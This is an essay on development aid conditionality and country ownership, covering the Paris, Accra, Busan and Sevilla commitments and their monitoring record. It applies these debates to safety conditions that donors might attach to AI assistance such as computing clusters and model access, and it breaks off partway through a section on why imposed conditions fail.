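# Country Ownership in Development Aid and Safety Conditions on AI Assistance

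## Aid, conditions and what counts as an AI safety condition

Country ownership is the principle that a country receiving development aid sets its own priorities and leads the work the aid supports. Conditionality means making aid depend on something the recipient does, promises or refrains from doing. Donors have tried to combine the two for decades, with considerable friction. The dispute now extends to AI, as some researchers suggest tying help with AI to safety commitments, while many people in developing countries object that others write the safety rules.

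In a hypothetical case, the government of a low-income country wants AI for its health service, farm advisers and universities. It asks a donor for a computing cluster (a hall of specialised chips, with the power and cooling to run them) and access to a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. The donor is willing, but in return it asks the government to guard the cluster against theft and intrusion, keep records of who runs large jobs on it, forbid certain uses of the model, and pass a law on dangerous AI development. The country's digital strategy mentions none of these conditions. The minister who receives the list could reasonably see some of them as routine and others as a foreign government drafting her country's laws.

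### Who gives aid, and what counts as aid

Most aid statistics cover the members of the Development Assistance Committee (DAC), a group of donor governments within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's *Official development assistance* defines a flow as aid only if an official agency provides it, its main objective is the economic development and welfare of developing countries, and it is a grant or a loan on soft terms. A loan to the government of a low-income country is soft if its grant element is at least 45 per cent, meaning that the future repayments, discounted at 9 per cent a year, are worth no more than 55 per cent of the sum lent. Military equipment does not count as aid, nor does nuclear energy for non-civilian purposes.

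A state-funded cluster for hospitals and universities would probably pass these tests. Free model access from an AI company would fail the first because a company is not an official agency, even though it would be acting as a donor in every other respect. The term AI assistance therefore has to be broader than official aid. It covers computing power, model access, data, training, money or advice given to help a country use, build or govern AI. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) use "benefit sharing" for efforts to speed up international access to AI's economic and social gains. They also include transferring part of the profits or tax revenue that AI generates.

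DAC members gave 174.3 billion dollars in 2025, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). That was 23.1 per cent less in real terms than the year before, the largest annual fall on record. Germany and the United States gave about 29 billion dollars each, followed by the United Kingdom, Japan and France. Twelve governments outside the DAC reported another 13.3 billion. China is not among the twelve, but *The Evolution of Aid Conditionality* (Guillaumont, Boussichas and Dsouza, 2023), a review of two decades of research, counts it among the new donors that are becoming major lenders.

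In the hypothetical request, a government asking for a cluster now would be asking donors whose budgets are shrinking, which probably weakens its bargaining position. An offer from a lender with fewer visible conditions would strengthen it.

Official vocabulary has softened over the years. Many recent texts call the donor a "development partner", and the Paris Declaration of 2005, in which donors promised to respect country ownership, calls the recipient a "partner country". "Donor" and "recipient" are easier to follow here, because a condition presupposes that one side has something the other wants.

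### From negotiation to sanction

Guillaumont and colleagues treat aid as conditional when the recipient must meet at least one explicit condition to get it. They concede that the boundary isn't sharp, since all aid follows from some agreement or eligibility rule. Tony Killick, in his foreword to Gunatilaka's *Conditionality and the Political Economy of Policy Reform in Latin America* (1997), called conditionality "an exchange of money for policy action". Following Killick, Gunatilaka separates "hard-core" conditions, which a government accepts only because it urgently needs the money, from "pro forma" ones, which it would have carried out anyway. Both kinds may be worded identically in an agreement, so the text alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

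The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that struggle to meet their foreign payments, has the most elaborate procedure. As the IMF describes it, the government first sets out its programme in a letter of intent. It may have to complete some steps, known as prior actions, before the IMF approves any money. The IMF then pays most loans in instalments and checks progress against several kinds of commitment. Some are firm numerical targets within the government's control, such as a limit on external borrowing. Others are looser numerical targets, or reforms that are hard to quantify. The IMF's Executive Board reviews the programme periodically and may grant a waiver if the government misses a firm target, for instance because the miss was small or the government is already correcting it.

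Bangladesh's 4.7 billion dollar IMF programme came with 20 conditions, as The Daily Star reported in *Govt commits to 20 IMF conditions*. Two were numerical limits: a minimum level of international reserves and a budget deficit of no more than 3.3 per cent of national output.

The World Bank relies more on conditions that must be met before it approves funding. *Policy-Based Financing at the World Bank* (Bogetić and Chelsky, 2023) explains that when the Bank supports a government's general budget, Bank staff and the government agree on a set of reforms through what the Bank calls policy dialogue. The government must complete every required reform step, or "prior action", before the Bank's Board approves the operation. The money then goes into the national budget without being tied to particular items, and results indicators with deadlines show whether the reforms are working.

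The consequences of a breach depend on the donor. DFID, then the British aid ministry, stated in its *Glossary of terms used by the Department for International Development* that an unmet condition will generally lead to an interruption or suspension of aid. Under the UK Government's *Partnerships for poverty reduction* (2005), Britain would consider cutting or interrupting aid if a government moved far from the agreed objectives, significantly violated human rights or other international obligations, or let its financial controls break down. It would first talk to that government and assess how a cut would affect the poor.

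Much of this system depends on paying money in instalments, which give the donor something to hold back at each review. The hypothetical cluster is harder to divide. Once the chips are running, the donor can refuse spare parts and further deliveries, but it can't easily take back the chips. Conditions on hardware would therefore tend to come before delivery, as prior actions. Access to a model on the provider's own servers is closer to an instalment, because the provider can end it on any day. With an open-weight model, the donor has nothing to withhold, because anyone with suitable hardware can download the trained parameters and run them.

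Aid conditions and AI safety conditions also differ in what a donor can measure. IMF guidelines allow conditions on outcomes and on actions, including refraining from an action. Outcome conditions suit country ownership because the recipient chooses how to reach the result. But they work poorly for preventing rare disasters, since a year without one is almost no evidence that the precautions worked. An AI safety condition would therefore nearly always have to specify actions.

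### Kinds of condition

Conditions on national policy are the most familiar kind and the most disputed. They require a government to change something that applies across the country, such as a tariff, a subsidy or the ownership of a state company. The UK Government distinguished a milder kind, the process condition, which covers how a government makes policy, for example by consulting poor people, without specifying what the policy should be.

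Conditions on how a project is run cover its tenders, purchases, payments and evaluation, and donors usually justify them as protection against waste and corruption. They also raise a less prominent question about ownership, which is whether the donor uses its own procedures or relies on country systems, meaning the recipient's own arrangements for budgeting, procurement, audit and monitoring. The distinction between project and policy conditions is not always clear. For example, Guillaumont and colleagues mention finance for a rail investment that is conditional on reform of the railway company.

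A restriction on use covers the money or equipment a donor provides, but not the recipient country's other policies. The donor provides the aid on the understanding that the recipient will not use it for another purpose.

Selection comes before any of these, when the donor decides which countries may receive the aid. Donors usually judge countries by the quality of their policies or institutions, reasoning that the same money does more good in a well-run setting. The Center for Global Development, an American research institute, gives the example of an agency that offers extra grants only to countries whose public-sector performance meets independently assessed criteria. A selection rule doesn't have to be negotiated, but it works much like a policy condition if a government changes its policies to qualify, as some may.

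An AI safety condition, which could take any of these forms, is a requirement that a donor attaches to AI assistance to lower catastrophic risk. This includes security requirements that serve that aim. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as from a biological attack prepared with AI's help, an AI-assisted cyberattack that disables power or hospitals across a region, or a loss of human control over AI systems that act against people's intentions. The definition does not depend on how likely any of these is.

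In the hypothetical case the forms would look something like this:

| Kind of condition | Possible safety requirement | What the donor can do after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| National policy | Parliament passes a law on dangerous AI development before the cluster ships | Delay delivery; later, refuse further help |
| Running of the project | The operator controls entry to the building, logs large computing jobs and admits auditors | Suspend funding, maintenance or training |
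| Use of supplied goods | The government agrees not to use the cluster or the model for listed purposes, or to pass the chips on | End model access; ask for the hardware back, with little means to enforce it |
| Selection | The donor offers clusters only to countries that already meet a security standard | Exclude the country from the next round |

The same worry can lead to more than one kind of condition. A donor that fears theft of a model's parameters might ask for a national law on computer crime, or for better locks and access controls in one building. The second request interferes much less in the country's affairs, which is a reason to try it first, but it doesn't cover other computers in the country.

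Many conditions that a donor might set fall outside the definition. A requirement to buy the donor's chips is not a safety condition, even if the donor calls it one. A requirement to adopt a privacy law or to test hiring software for bias is not one either, unless it also lowers catastrophic risk. Such rules may be worth having for other reasons.

### Structural adjustment

Suspicion of any new condition has a history. Before 1979, as *What came before* recounts, the World Bank lent overwhelmingly for specific projects such as roads and power plants. In 1980 it began structural adjustment lending, which gave governments broad financial support in exchange for economic reforms, and the IMF's conditions also spread beyond their earlier narrow monetary and budget targets. The Bretton Woods Project's *UK cuts through World Bank spin on conditionality* (2005) reports that the Bank's own review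 counted an average of 35 conditions in the late 1980s and about 12 in 2005, though the later figure leaves out a growing number of "benchmarks". Critics objected that lenders imposed the terms without real consultation, pushed privatisation and trade reform whether or not these suited the country, and paid too little attention to the poor. Gunatilaka writes that many Latin Americans at first saw the lenders as agents of Northern industry, but that this hostility later changed a great deal. The UK Government acknowledged a growing discomfort that governments were becoming more accountable to donors than to their own people. In Paris in 2005, donors undertook to address this complaint about who decides, which is separate from the question of whether the loans achieved their aims.

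### Whom a condition protects

Lenders defended most adjustment conditions as good for the borrower. They argued that lower inflation and sounder budgets would make the country richer and aid more effective. When a government disagreed, the dispute was over who could better judge the country's interests, and lenders could easily be accused of paternalism, which means overriding someone's choice for that person's own good.

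Other conditions are meant to promote global public goods, which Guillaumont and colleagues list as a separate purpose from the recipient's own development. Their main example is climate policy. Money for adapting to a hotter climate helps the country that receives it, and the conditions on it resemble those on ordinary aid. Money for cutting emissions benefits people everywhere, and reaching the target requires the widest possible cooperation. On the reading they report, this makes the relationship less unequal, because donors need the developing country to take part and it can refuse.

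One way to tell the two purposes apart is to imagine that the recipient government understands a danger to its own country and decides to accept it. A donor who still insists on a condition meant only for that country's good is overruling an informed choice, but a condition meant to protect people elsewhere still stands, because a government can't accept a risk on their behalf. If the donor in the hypothetical case requires a maintenance contract so that the cluster doesn't break down after two years, the condition mainly protects the recipient, which would bear most of the loss. Controls against using the model to design a pathogen also protect people in other countries, since an epidemic would spread to them and they had no say in the agreement.

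Real conditions often serve both purposes. The IMF wants borrowers to avoid measures that harm "national or international prosperity", and it wants its loans repaid so that other members can use the money. Human-rights conditions don't fit either purpose well, because they protect people inside the country from the government that signs the agreement.

Guillaumont and colleagues also list the donor's own interest as a motive for conditions, as when aid depends on an agreement to limit migration, though donors have reason not to advertise this motive. The donor's citizens are among the third parties a safety condition might protect, so self-interest alone doesn't discredit it. But the same condition could also serve gatekeeping, which means using rules to keep control over who obtains a technology. Dennis and colleagues suggest that tying AI's benefits to compliance with safety protocols could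 draw countries into international cooperation, but they also warn that powerful actors could use benefit sharing to pressure weaker ones into policies against their own interests.

The conditions on the donor's list differ in whom they protect. Guarding the cluster protects the recipient's investment as well as outsiders. Records of large computing jobs mainly help outsiders, and they could expose local researchers' work to a foreign government. A ban on certain uses might cover weapons design, or it might cover products that compete with the donor's own companies. The minister would need to see a draft of the law before she could say whom it protects.

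## What donors promised in Paris, Accra and Busan, and what they did

A minister objecting to the donor's list would probably start with the Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness. Ministers from rich and poor countries and the heads of the large development banks and aid agencies agreed on it in March 2005 (OECD 2005). The Declaration is a political statement, not a treaty, and no court or panel rules on breaches. The signatories relied on "peer pressure", regular surveys and targets for 2010.

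Most of the Paris Declaration's fifty paragraphs concern efficiency, for example by having donors send joint missions instead of separate ones. The part on conditions is short, and its wording leaves donors more discretion than the word "ownership" might suggest.

### Leadership, conditions and safeguards in the Paris text

In paragraph 14, recipients, called partner countries, commit to lead in writing and carrying out their development strategies, to consult broadly throughout, to turn the strategies into budgets, and to coordinate aid. Paragraph 15 gives donors one duty in return, which is to respect this leadership and help strengthen the capacity to exercise it. A government that has no strategy, or that wrote one without consulting anyone, has not met its commitments. A footnote extends "national development strategies" to strategies for a single sector or theme, so a digital strategy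 would count.

In paragraph 16 of the Paris Declaration, donors promise to draw their conditions, "whenever possible", from the partner country's own strategy or its annual review of progress. They may add others "only when a sound justification exists", and must do so transparently and in close consultation with other donors and stakeholders. A donor could still add an AI safety condition that appears nowhere in the partner country's plans if it met these three requirements.

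These commitments are not very demanding as written. The signatories didn't define a sound justification or name anyone to judge one, so in practice each donor assesses its own case. The recipient government is presumably the most important of the "stakeholders", but the paragraph doesn't require its consent. The text supports both a donor who emphasizes "whenever possible" and a recipient who emphasizes "only".

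Donors also promised to link their money to a single framework of conditions, or to a manageable set of indicators, derived from the national strategy. Donors could still set different conditions, but the aim was to spare governments a separate and possibly contradictory list from each one. In paragraph 45, donors also promised not to ask for new performance indicators that are inconsistent with the national strategy.

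In paragraph 21, donors commit to using country systems "to the maximum extent possible", provided the systems give assurance that aid will go to its agreed purposes. Where a donor can't use them, it should add safeguards in ways that strengthen the country's systems rather than undermine them. For example, a donor that distrusts a ministry's purchasing office could pay for extra auditors in the national audit office, or it could open its own office, with its own staff and rules, to buy everything the project needs. Either would protect the money, but only the extra auditors would leave the country better able to protect later projects. Donors separately promised to avoid setting up parallel offices of their own as far as they could.

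The closest thing to a safety rule in the Declaration is a pair of paragraphs on environmental impact assessments, which are studies, done before a project begins, of the harm it might do. In paragraph 40 the signatories mention climate change, desertification and loss of biodiversity, which all cross borders. In paragraph 41 donors and partner countries commit to strengthen their use of these assessments, to follow common procedures that include consultation, and to develop similar assessments for whole sectors and national policies. They also commit to build specialist capacity for analysis and for enforcing environmental law.

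The ministers who promised country ownership saw no contradiction in also asking for a risk study before a project goes ahead. This precedent is useful to anyone defending safety conditions on AI assistance, but it has limits. Donors and recipient governments made the commitment together, after donors had spent years harmonizing their assessment procedures. An assessment also requires a government to consider a risk before deciding, but leaves the decision to the government. The precedent therefore supports requiring a procedure better than it supports requiring a law.

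### What Accra and Busan changed

In September 2008 the High Level Forum on Aid Effectiveness met in Ghana and endorsed the *Accra Agenda for Action* (2008). More than 80 developing countries took part, according to the OECD's summary of the agenda.

Paragraph 25 is stricter on conditions than anything in the Paris text. Donors promise to work with developing countries towards "a limited set of mutually agreed conditions" based on national strategies. Paris had asked donors to consult, whereas mutual agreement requires the recipient's consent. Both sides also promise, "beginning now", to regularly publish all conditions linked to payments. Publication lets a parliament debate the terms, and a donor may hesitate to set a condition it would have to defend in the recipient's newspapers. The signatories also favour more conditions on results, which leave the method to the recipient but, for reasons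 already given, are poorly suited to preventing rare disasters.

In Accra, donors also strengthened their promise on country systems, agreeing to use them as the "first option" for aid to activities that the public sector manages. A donor that chose another route had to state its reasons openly and review the choice periodically. Donors also aimed to send at least half of their government-to-government aid through the recipients' own financial systems. If a system needed reform, the recipient would lead in deciding what to change and in what order.

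Two less prominent passages in the Accra Agenda matter for global risks. In paragraph 13, donors and developing countries promise to design policies consistent with their "agreed international commitments" on gender equality, human rights, disability and the environment. Country ownership therefore never meant that only the national plan counted, but any outside standard has to be one the country itself has accepted, rather than one a donor wrote alone. In paragraph 19, donors promise to respond to new global challenges by using existing aid channels, and strengthening them if necessary, before creating separate ones.

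The next forum, the Fourth High Level Forum on Aid Effectiveness, met in Busan, South Korea, in late 2011 and produced the *Busan Partnership for Effective Development Co-operation* (2011). Its first principle is "ownership of development priorities by developing countries", on the grounds that partnerships can succeed only if developing countries lead them. In the next paragraph the signatories promise to deepen the "democratic ownership" of development policies. The word "democratic" changed whose agreement counts, and the signatories later give parliaments and local governments a role in securing that ownership.

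Busan, though, has no clause of its own on policy conditions. Those who had endorsed Paris and Accra promised to carry out their earlier commitments in full, so paragraph 16 still applied only to them. The signatories agreed to publish the terms and conditions of publicly funded development activities, "subject to legitimate concerns about commercially sensitive information". A company that supplies chips or model access to an aid project could plausibly invoke that exception.

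Busan made the use of country systems the "default approach". A donor that doesn't fully use them must explain why and discuss with the government what would have to change. But the donor decides, after a joint assessment, how far it can use the systems, and this is clearer in the Busan text than in the Paris and Accra texts.

The larger change was in who signed. The Paris Declaration was agreed among governments and official agencies, with some civil society organisations present. Its list of participants includes China, marks Brazil as "to be confirmed", and omits India. By 2011 these countries were important providers as well as recipients of aid, and donors wanted them in the agreement. Busan also brought in representatives of parliaments, local government, civil society and private organisations as participants in their own right.

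China, India and Brazil joined the Busan agreement on terms that left them largely free to decide what to do, because its commitments are "the reference for South-South partners on a voluntary basis" (paragraph 2). South-South co-operation means aid and other help between developing countries. These providers "still face poverty at home" and remain eligible for aid themselves, so they share the agreement's principles but have different commitments (paragraph 14). The Accra signatories had already stated that South-South co-operation aims not to interfere in internal affairs.

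Negotiators had reason to accept this bargain, since a text that China rejected would have covered a shrinking share of the world's aid, and voluntary reference was probably the most they could get. But a government that can quote paragraph 16 to Germany or Japan has no equivalent text to quote to Beijing. If China does refrain from interfering, the recipient loses little on policy conditions. It loses more on publication, because nothing obliges a voluntary participant to disclose its terms.

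### The norm restated in Sevilla

Governments returned to the subject in mid-2025, at a UN conference on financing for development in Sevilla. The United States withdrew from the negotiations and announced it would not attend, according to Global Issues' *Ahead of UN summit, countries finalise landmark 'Compromiso de Sevilla'* (2025). The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting *Sevilla Commitment* (2025) in August by 158 votes to 2, with one abstention.

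UN DESA, the UN's department for economic and social affairs, published the June text before the conference. In it, governments undertake to "elevate country ownership and leadership by developing countries" as core principles of development co-operation. They call on donors to respond to country plans, sign multi-year agreements, and strengthen national systems instead of setting up parallel ones. They also reconfirm their respective commitments to untie aid, which means letting recipients buy from suppliers outside the donor country.

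These paragraphs contain no general rule on conditions, though they do rule out one that would force a country to organise its own leadership in a way donors approve. Countries may set up national platforms to coordinate donors, but having such a platform "should not be a pre-condition for receiving development assistance".

Observers disagree about how much Sevilla achieved. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, called it a major win for the global South and listed stronger country leadership as one of the agreement's three guiding principles. Eurodad, a network of European civil society organisations, argued in *Ambitious UN Financing for Development outcome derailed by global north* that negotiators had significantly weakened the early language on debt, tax and development co-operation. Carnegie gave credit for reaching an agreement in a bad year for co-operation,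 whereas Eurodad compared the result with the opening draft. Sevilla repeats the ownership principle with more emphasis, but the relevant paragraphs set no numerical target and no test for conditions set by outsiders.

### How the indicators work

The Paris signatories chose twelve indicators so they could check on one another. Several definitions changed in later surveys, but the main ideas stayed the same. This selection gives the targets from the OECD text.

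| What the indicator counts | Target for 2010 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with a development strategy that has clear priorities and a link to the budget | At least 75 per cent of partner countries | Who wrote the strategy, and whether donors shaped it |
| Share of aid to government that appears in the national budget | At least 85 per cent, and half the previous gap | Who chose the purpose of the aid |
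| Donors that use the country's financial management | All donors in countries with the best systems, 90 per cent where systems are moderately good | Countries with weaker scores, for which there was no target |
| Parallel units that run aid projects | Two-thirds fewer | How much control the remaining units have |
| Aid that donors pay in the year they scheduled | Half the previous shortfall | Whether a government can see more than a year ahead |
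| Share of aid from individual donor governments that is untied | "Continued progress" | Which firms actually win the contracts |
| Countries where donors and government assess each other's progress | All partner countries | Whether a bad assessment has consequences |

The Paris text lists only the first row under ownership, and that row measures something the recipient does. A country could score well with a strategy that consultants wrote to please its lenders. Another could score badly because its cabinet argues about priorities every year and never produces a tidy plan, even though outsiders have little influence on its decisions.

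The budget indicator can mislead in both directions. A programme that a donor designs alone counts as a success if the finance ministry then enters it in the budget. If a government asks a charity to run rural clinics with donor money and the money bypasses the budget, that counts as a failure, even though the government chose the arrangement. The indicator is still useful because a finance minister can't plan around aid they can't see, and a parliament can't scrutinise money that is missing from the documents it receives.

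Donors also made their duty to use country systems depend on a score. For the financial management targets, that score is the World Bank's rating of a country's policies and institutions, so one of the lenders grades the systems that all of them promised to use. Even so, one unnamed donor recorded reservations about how to judge procurement systems and about which reform programmes were good enough.

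The most serious gap is that none of the twelve indicators counts conditions or records who proposed them and whether the government wanted them. The first promise in paragraph 16, to base support on national strategies, has an indicator, but the promises to draw conditions from those strategies and to justify any others do not. The donors' duty in paragraph 15 to respect the recipient's leadership has no indicator either. The surveys can therefore show donors bypassing a government's budget and accounts, but they can't show directly how often donors overrule its policies.

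### The record up to 2011

In the 2008 Accra Agenda, the signatories wrote that progress was "too slow" and that donors often failed to use country systems "even when there are good-quality country systems". The second point is an admission about the donors' own conduct, because they usually defend avoiding a country's systems by saying those systems are weak.

The OECD's final survey, *Aid Effectiveness 2005–10* (2011), covered 78 countries and territories, using figures that governments collected with the donors working in each country. The signatories had narrowly met one of thirteen global targets, for coordinating technical assistance. About 41 per cent of aid to governments appeared accurately in their budgets, against a target of 85 per cent. Donors put 48 per cent through national financial management systems, against a target of 55 per cent.

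An independent evaluation by Bernard Wood and colleagues (2011), which drew on more than fifty studies in 22 partner countries and 18 donor agencies, was more favourable. The evaluators found that, of the Declaration's five principles, country ownership had advanced furthest, and mutual accountability and management for results least. They also found that, with some striking exceptions, donors had changed their own practices less than recipients had.

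The two findings are largely compatible, because the survey compared numbers with ambitious targets, while the evaluators judged the direction of change from documents, interviews and country studies. A finance ministry may well have been leading its meetings with donors more firmly than in 2005 while most of the donors' money still bypassed its budget. The evaluators were better placed to notice this leadership, but their judgements are harder to check, and the people they consulted often had a stake in the reforms. In Busan the signatories conceded that progress had been "uneven and neither fast nor far-reaching enough".

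### The record since Busan

Busan created the Global Partnership for Effective Development Co-operation to monitor these commitments. It ran monitoring rounds in 2014, 2016 and 2018, and a fourth from 2023 to 2026. Partner governments lead the exercise in their own countries, and more than a hundred have done so at least once since 2011. According to Development Finance International, a group that advises developing countries on finance, the first round showed virtually no progress since 2010 on untying aid or using country systems, but some on putting aid into national budgets. South-South providers did better on budgets and predictability than others, including the donors who had signed up in full.

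The OECD's *Making Development Co‑operation More Effective Progress Report 2026* (2026) gives the latest results, based on reports from 44 partner governments and 93 donors, along with civil society groups, trade unions and businesses in some countries. The share of aid that appears in national budgets fell from 61 per cent in 2018 to 41 per cent in 2026. Untied aid fell from 82 per cent of the DAC members' direct aid in 2017 to 79 per cent in 2024.

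The three-point decline over seven years is small, and could have happened because a few large donors changed what they fund. The twenty-point fall in budget coverage is hard to dismiss. Some of it may come from a change in which countries reported, since participation differs from round to round, and the countries reported at different times between 2023 and 2026. But budget coverage is now back at about the level of the 2011 survey, which used a somewhat different definition, and is less than half of the original target.

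The figure for one country can be far lower. Otterstedt and De Fraia (2026) report in *Aid is shrinking* that when monitoring began in Zambia, only 9 per cent of the aid for its public sector appeared in the national budget. On average, over the three-year planning period, only a quarter of its donors shared their spending plans. A finance minister in that position has few means of directing aid, whatever the national strategy contains. Annika Otterstedt works for Sweden's aid agency and Luca De Fraia for the charity ActionAid Italy, so the criticism comes from inside the aid system.

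Donors' longest-running failure is their limited use of country systems. In the 2026 round, the OECD found that the quality of public financial management had improved in key areas, yet donors made only modest use of it and used national procurement systems even less. Donors can reply that procurement and budget transparency still need work, and the OECD agrees, but it also blames donors' own rigid rules. The complaint is almost the same as the one from Accra eighteen years earlier, so it is hard to believe that donors are simply waiting for better systems.

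The UN uses the same monitoring to track a wider promise. *Global Partnership Monitoring*, from the Global Partnership for Effective Development Co-operation, explains that the exercise supplies data for the Sustainable Development Goal on respect for each country's "policy space", its freedom to set its own policies. This respect is measured by how far donors judge their projects by the country's own targets and results indicators, and donors' use of these has stagnated. Even with a perfect score, a donor could adopt all of a country's health targets and still insist on a law the country doesn't want.

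Almost all the recipient governments have a national development plan, but only about half publish reports on its progress. Their parliaments tend to receive information about aid only when they ask for it. Fewer than two-thirds of donors publish their strategies for the countries they work in. The Accra promise to publish all conditions was more demanding, and no headline figure measures whether donors kept it.

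The report also covers 28 recipients and 24 donor governments on a broader UN measure of how well they monitor the effectiveness of aid. Of these 52, 62 per cent declined. Otterstedt and De Fraia report that seven recipients and eight donors made progress, so donors did slightly better than recipients, though neither group did well.

Governments have started to respond through what the Global Partnership calls action dialogues. A partner government brings together its donors, civil society and others to discuss its own monitoring results, then publishes what each group promises to do. In Zambia's dialogue in 2025, donors agreed to share their medium-term spending plans for inclusion in the budget, and the government agreed to send parliament an annual report on all the aid it receives. These commitments are specific enough to check, but they are still only promises, and donors had already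 agreed in Accra to provide three- to five-year spending plans.

### Aid cuts

Donors are now breaking their promises of predictable aid most directly, by cutting it. According to the OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026), five donors accounted for 93 per cent of the record fall in aid in 2025, and the United States alone for 70 per cent. The OECD expects aid to fall a further 6.9 per cent in 2026, to 152 billion dollars net of loan repayments, the lowest level since 2014. It expects aid in 2028 to be 9.9 per cent below the 2025 figure.

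These projections draw on public announcements and a survey that 23 of 34 members and associates answered. Where neither source was available, they assume that donors will keep giving the same share of national income. The OECD acknowledges that this assumption may hide further cuts. Devpolicy Blog's *The confederacy of cutters* (2026) treats an earlier OECD outlook, from April 2026, as a best case, because the OECD's central forecast for 2025, made that June and also based on donors' stated plans, was 19 billion dollars too high. The blog's central estimate is that aid in 2028 will be about 40 per cent below its 2023 peak. Given the recent record, the lower forecast seems safer for planning.

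The poorest countries lose the most from aid cuts. Direct aid from DAC members to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3 per cent in 2025, and the OECD projects another 11.6 per cent fall in 2026. Across all countries, health aid may fall by 29 to 46 per cent between 2024 and 2026. Many of the countries that depend most on aid get it from very few donors. If one of those donors leaves, the government has to rewrite its budget, even if that donor had carefully aligned its projects with the national strategy.

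Cuts of this size also change what the older percentages mean, because a donor could improve its score on untied aid or budget coverage by closing its worst projects, without giving a recipient any more control. In the Paris Declaration, donors promised reliable multi-year commitments and payments on schedule because a government can't lead a programme that may lose its funding partway through. According to the OECD, aid remains fairly predictable within the year, but its predictability over several years has stagnated.

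### What "ownership" means

People who praise country ownership may mean either control or commitment. Lindsay Whitfield and Alastair Fraser, in *The Politics of Aid* (2009), treat ownership as the degree of control a recipient government has over designing and carrying out its policies. James Boughton, then the IMF's historian, defined ownership in 2003 as officials willingly accepting responsibility for an agreed programme they have to carry out, because they think it achievable and in their country's interest.

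The two definitions can give different answers in ordinary cases. Suppose donor staff draft a banking law, discuss it with the finance ministry for a year and win the officials over. The ministry owns the law on Boughton's definition, and it hardly matters who drafted it. If ownership means control, the answer depends on whether the ministry could have refused without losing money it badly needed. Now suppose the ministry rejects the draft and spends its budget on a scheme that the donor considers wasteful. That is quite a strong case of ownership as control, but there is nothing to own in Boughton's sense because there is no agreed programme.

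Lenders have reason to prefer the second meaning, in which a government owns a reform if its officials have come to agree with it. The preference is partly self-serving, because lenders can support this kind of ownership by persuading officials, without giving up a decision. But lenders also need to know whether officials intend to carry out the reforms they fund, and they can learn little about that from a government's formal right to refuse. Killick's "pro forma" conditions, which a government would have met anyway, are owned in this sense almost by definition. However, a donor could also claim that a government owns a reform after wearing its officials down, and an outsider would struggle to distinguish this from genuine persuasion.

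The Paris text leans towards ownership as control, since it refers to partner countries exercising leadership. Its indicator is compatible with either meaning, because a government can write an operational strategy out of conviction or because its lenders expect one. Accra's "mutually agreed conditions" are similarly ambiguous, because a government that urgently needs the money is less free to refuse.

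Willem Buiter, a former chief economist of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, argued for abandoning the term in *Country Ownership: A Term Whose Time Has Gone* (2007). He wrote that people had applied it to so many arrangements, including ones in which the country had little real say, that it obscured more than it explained. He objected more deeply to the word "country", because a country contains groups with conflicting interests and many governments represent few of their citizens. He thought "country-owned" often meant only that the people who own the country supported the programme.

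This is a strong objection to the way officials use the word. If a small ruling group accepts a loan, spends it on its supporters and leaves the next generation to repay it, it's odd to say that the country exercised ownership, and just as odd to say that a donor would have violated the country's ownership by refusing the loan. The objection is weaker against the underlying principle, because one can grant that "the country" is shorthand and still ask whether officials in the capital or officials in a donor agency made a particular decision.

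Donors and recipients took up the same complaint as Buiter, though without naming him, by requiring a wider range of people to take part. At Accra they recognised the "critical role and responsibility of parliaments" and promised to involve local authorities and civil society. At Busan they wrote "democratic ownership" into the text. This approach is sensible in principle, but the 2026 results suggest it has been weaker in practice. Parliaments see little without asking, and civil society groups told the monitors that consultations could be more inclusive and substantive.

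Treating citizens as the true owners also carries a danger, because a donor can claim to speak for them against their government and so reintroduce the conditions that ownership was supposed to limit. Requiring a public consultation before paying, for example, is still a condition. Defenders of ownership by governments can point out that a donor has no mandate from the recipient's citizens either, and usually knows less about what they want. But that defence is weakest where a government jails the people who might have told the donor that citizens want something else.

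The most workable approach is probably to ask who drafted a measure, who could have refused it and with what consequences, and which people inside the country had a say, rather than to treat ownership as a single property. Someone could ask these questions about any line on the minister's list. They would still leave out people in other countries whom her government's decision might harm, because every version of ownership is about who decides on behalf of the recipient. The Paris signatories came closest to considering those people in their paragraphs on environmental assessment.

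## Why imposed conditions often fail and when they hold

The case for country ownership rested on practical concerns as well as respect for sovereignty. In the 1990s economists, several of them at the World Bank, studied whether governments had carried out the reforms they promised in return for structural adjustment loans. Many concluded that governments had carried out the reforms they already wanted and found ways to avoid the others. If that is right, a donor who wants to attach a safety condition to AI assistance has to ask whether it would work, as well as whether it would be fair.

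It can be hard to tell when a condition has failed. *Rethinking Aid* (Gunning, 2001) listed four possible outcomes when a donor tries to buy a reform. The government may not adopt the reform, or may adopt one it would have adopted without aid. It may adopt the reform because of the aid and later reverse it, or adopt it because of the aid and keep it. The condition has fully worked only in the last case. A year after the loan, a reform the government had always planned and one it is about to reverse would both look like successes.

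### Why governments accept conditions they don't intend to meet

Reforms usually hurt early and bring benefits late, so lenders argued that a loan could carry a government through the painful period. Dollar and Svensson (1998), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programs?*, pointed out that the same money also makes it easier to avoid reform. A government running out of foreign currency can use a loan to pay for another year of imports without changing its policies. Since the lender can't reliably tell a committed government from one that is only short of money, the offer attracts both, a problem economists call adverse selection.

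Dollar and Svensson cite the economist Paul Collier, who observed that African governments almost never turned down a reform package, even when they had little intention of sustaining the reforms. In 1997, Collier concluded that "conditionality has failed". He argued that some governments had reformed and others had gone backwards for domestic political reasons that had little to do with aid.

Even a government that carries out a reform may abandon it later. Gunning gives the example of a government that prefers tariffs to free trade. It may open its markets while the aid lasts, but it has an incentive to close them again once it ends. Businesses that foresee this won't invest as though trade will stay free, so the reform produces fewer of the benefits that might have persuaded the government to keep it.

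### Why donors pay anyway

Donors withhold aid after a broken promise less often than their agreements suggest, and one reason is their concern for the poor. *When is foreign aid policy credible* (Svensson, 1997) models a donor that gives more aid where poor people need more help. A government that expects this has little incentive to reduce poverty, because success would reduce its aid. A condition could partly correct the incentive, but only if the donor could commit in advance to paying more after good performance than after bad. That commitment is hard to keep because, when the review comes, the people who most need help are those whose government has failed them. Svensson concluded that everyone might be better off if the donor handed part of its budget to an agency that cared less about poverty, presumably because recipients would believe that agency's threats. His statistical evidence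 for the model was preliminary.

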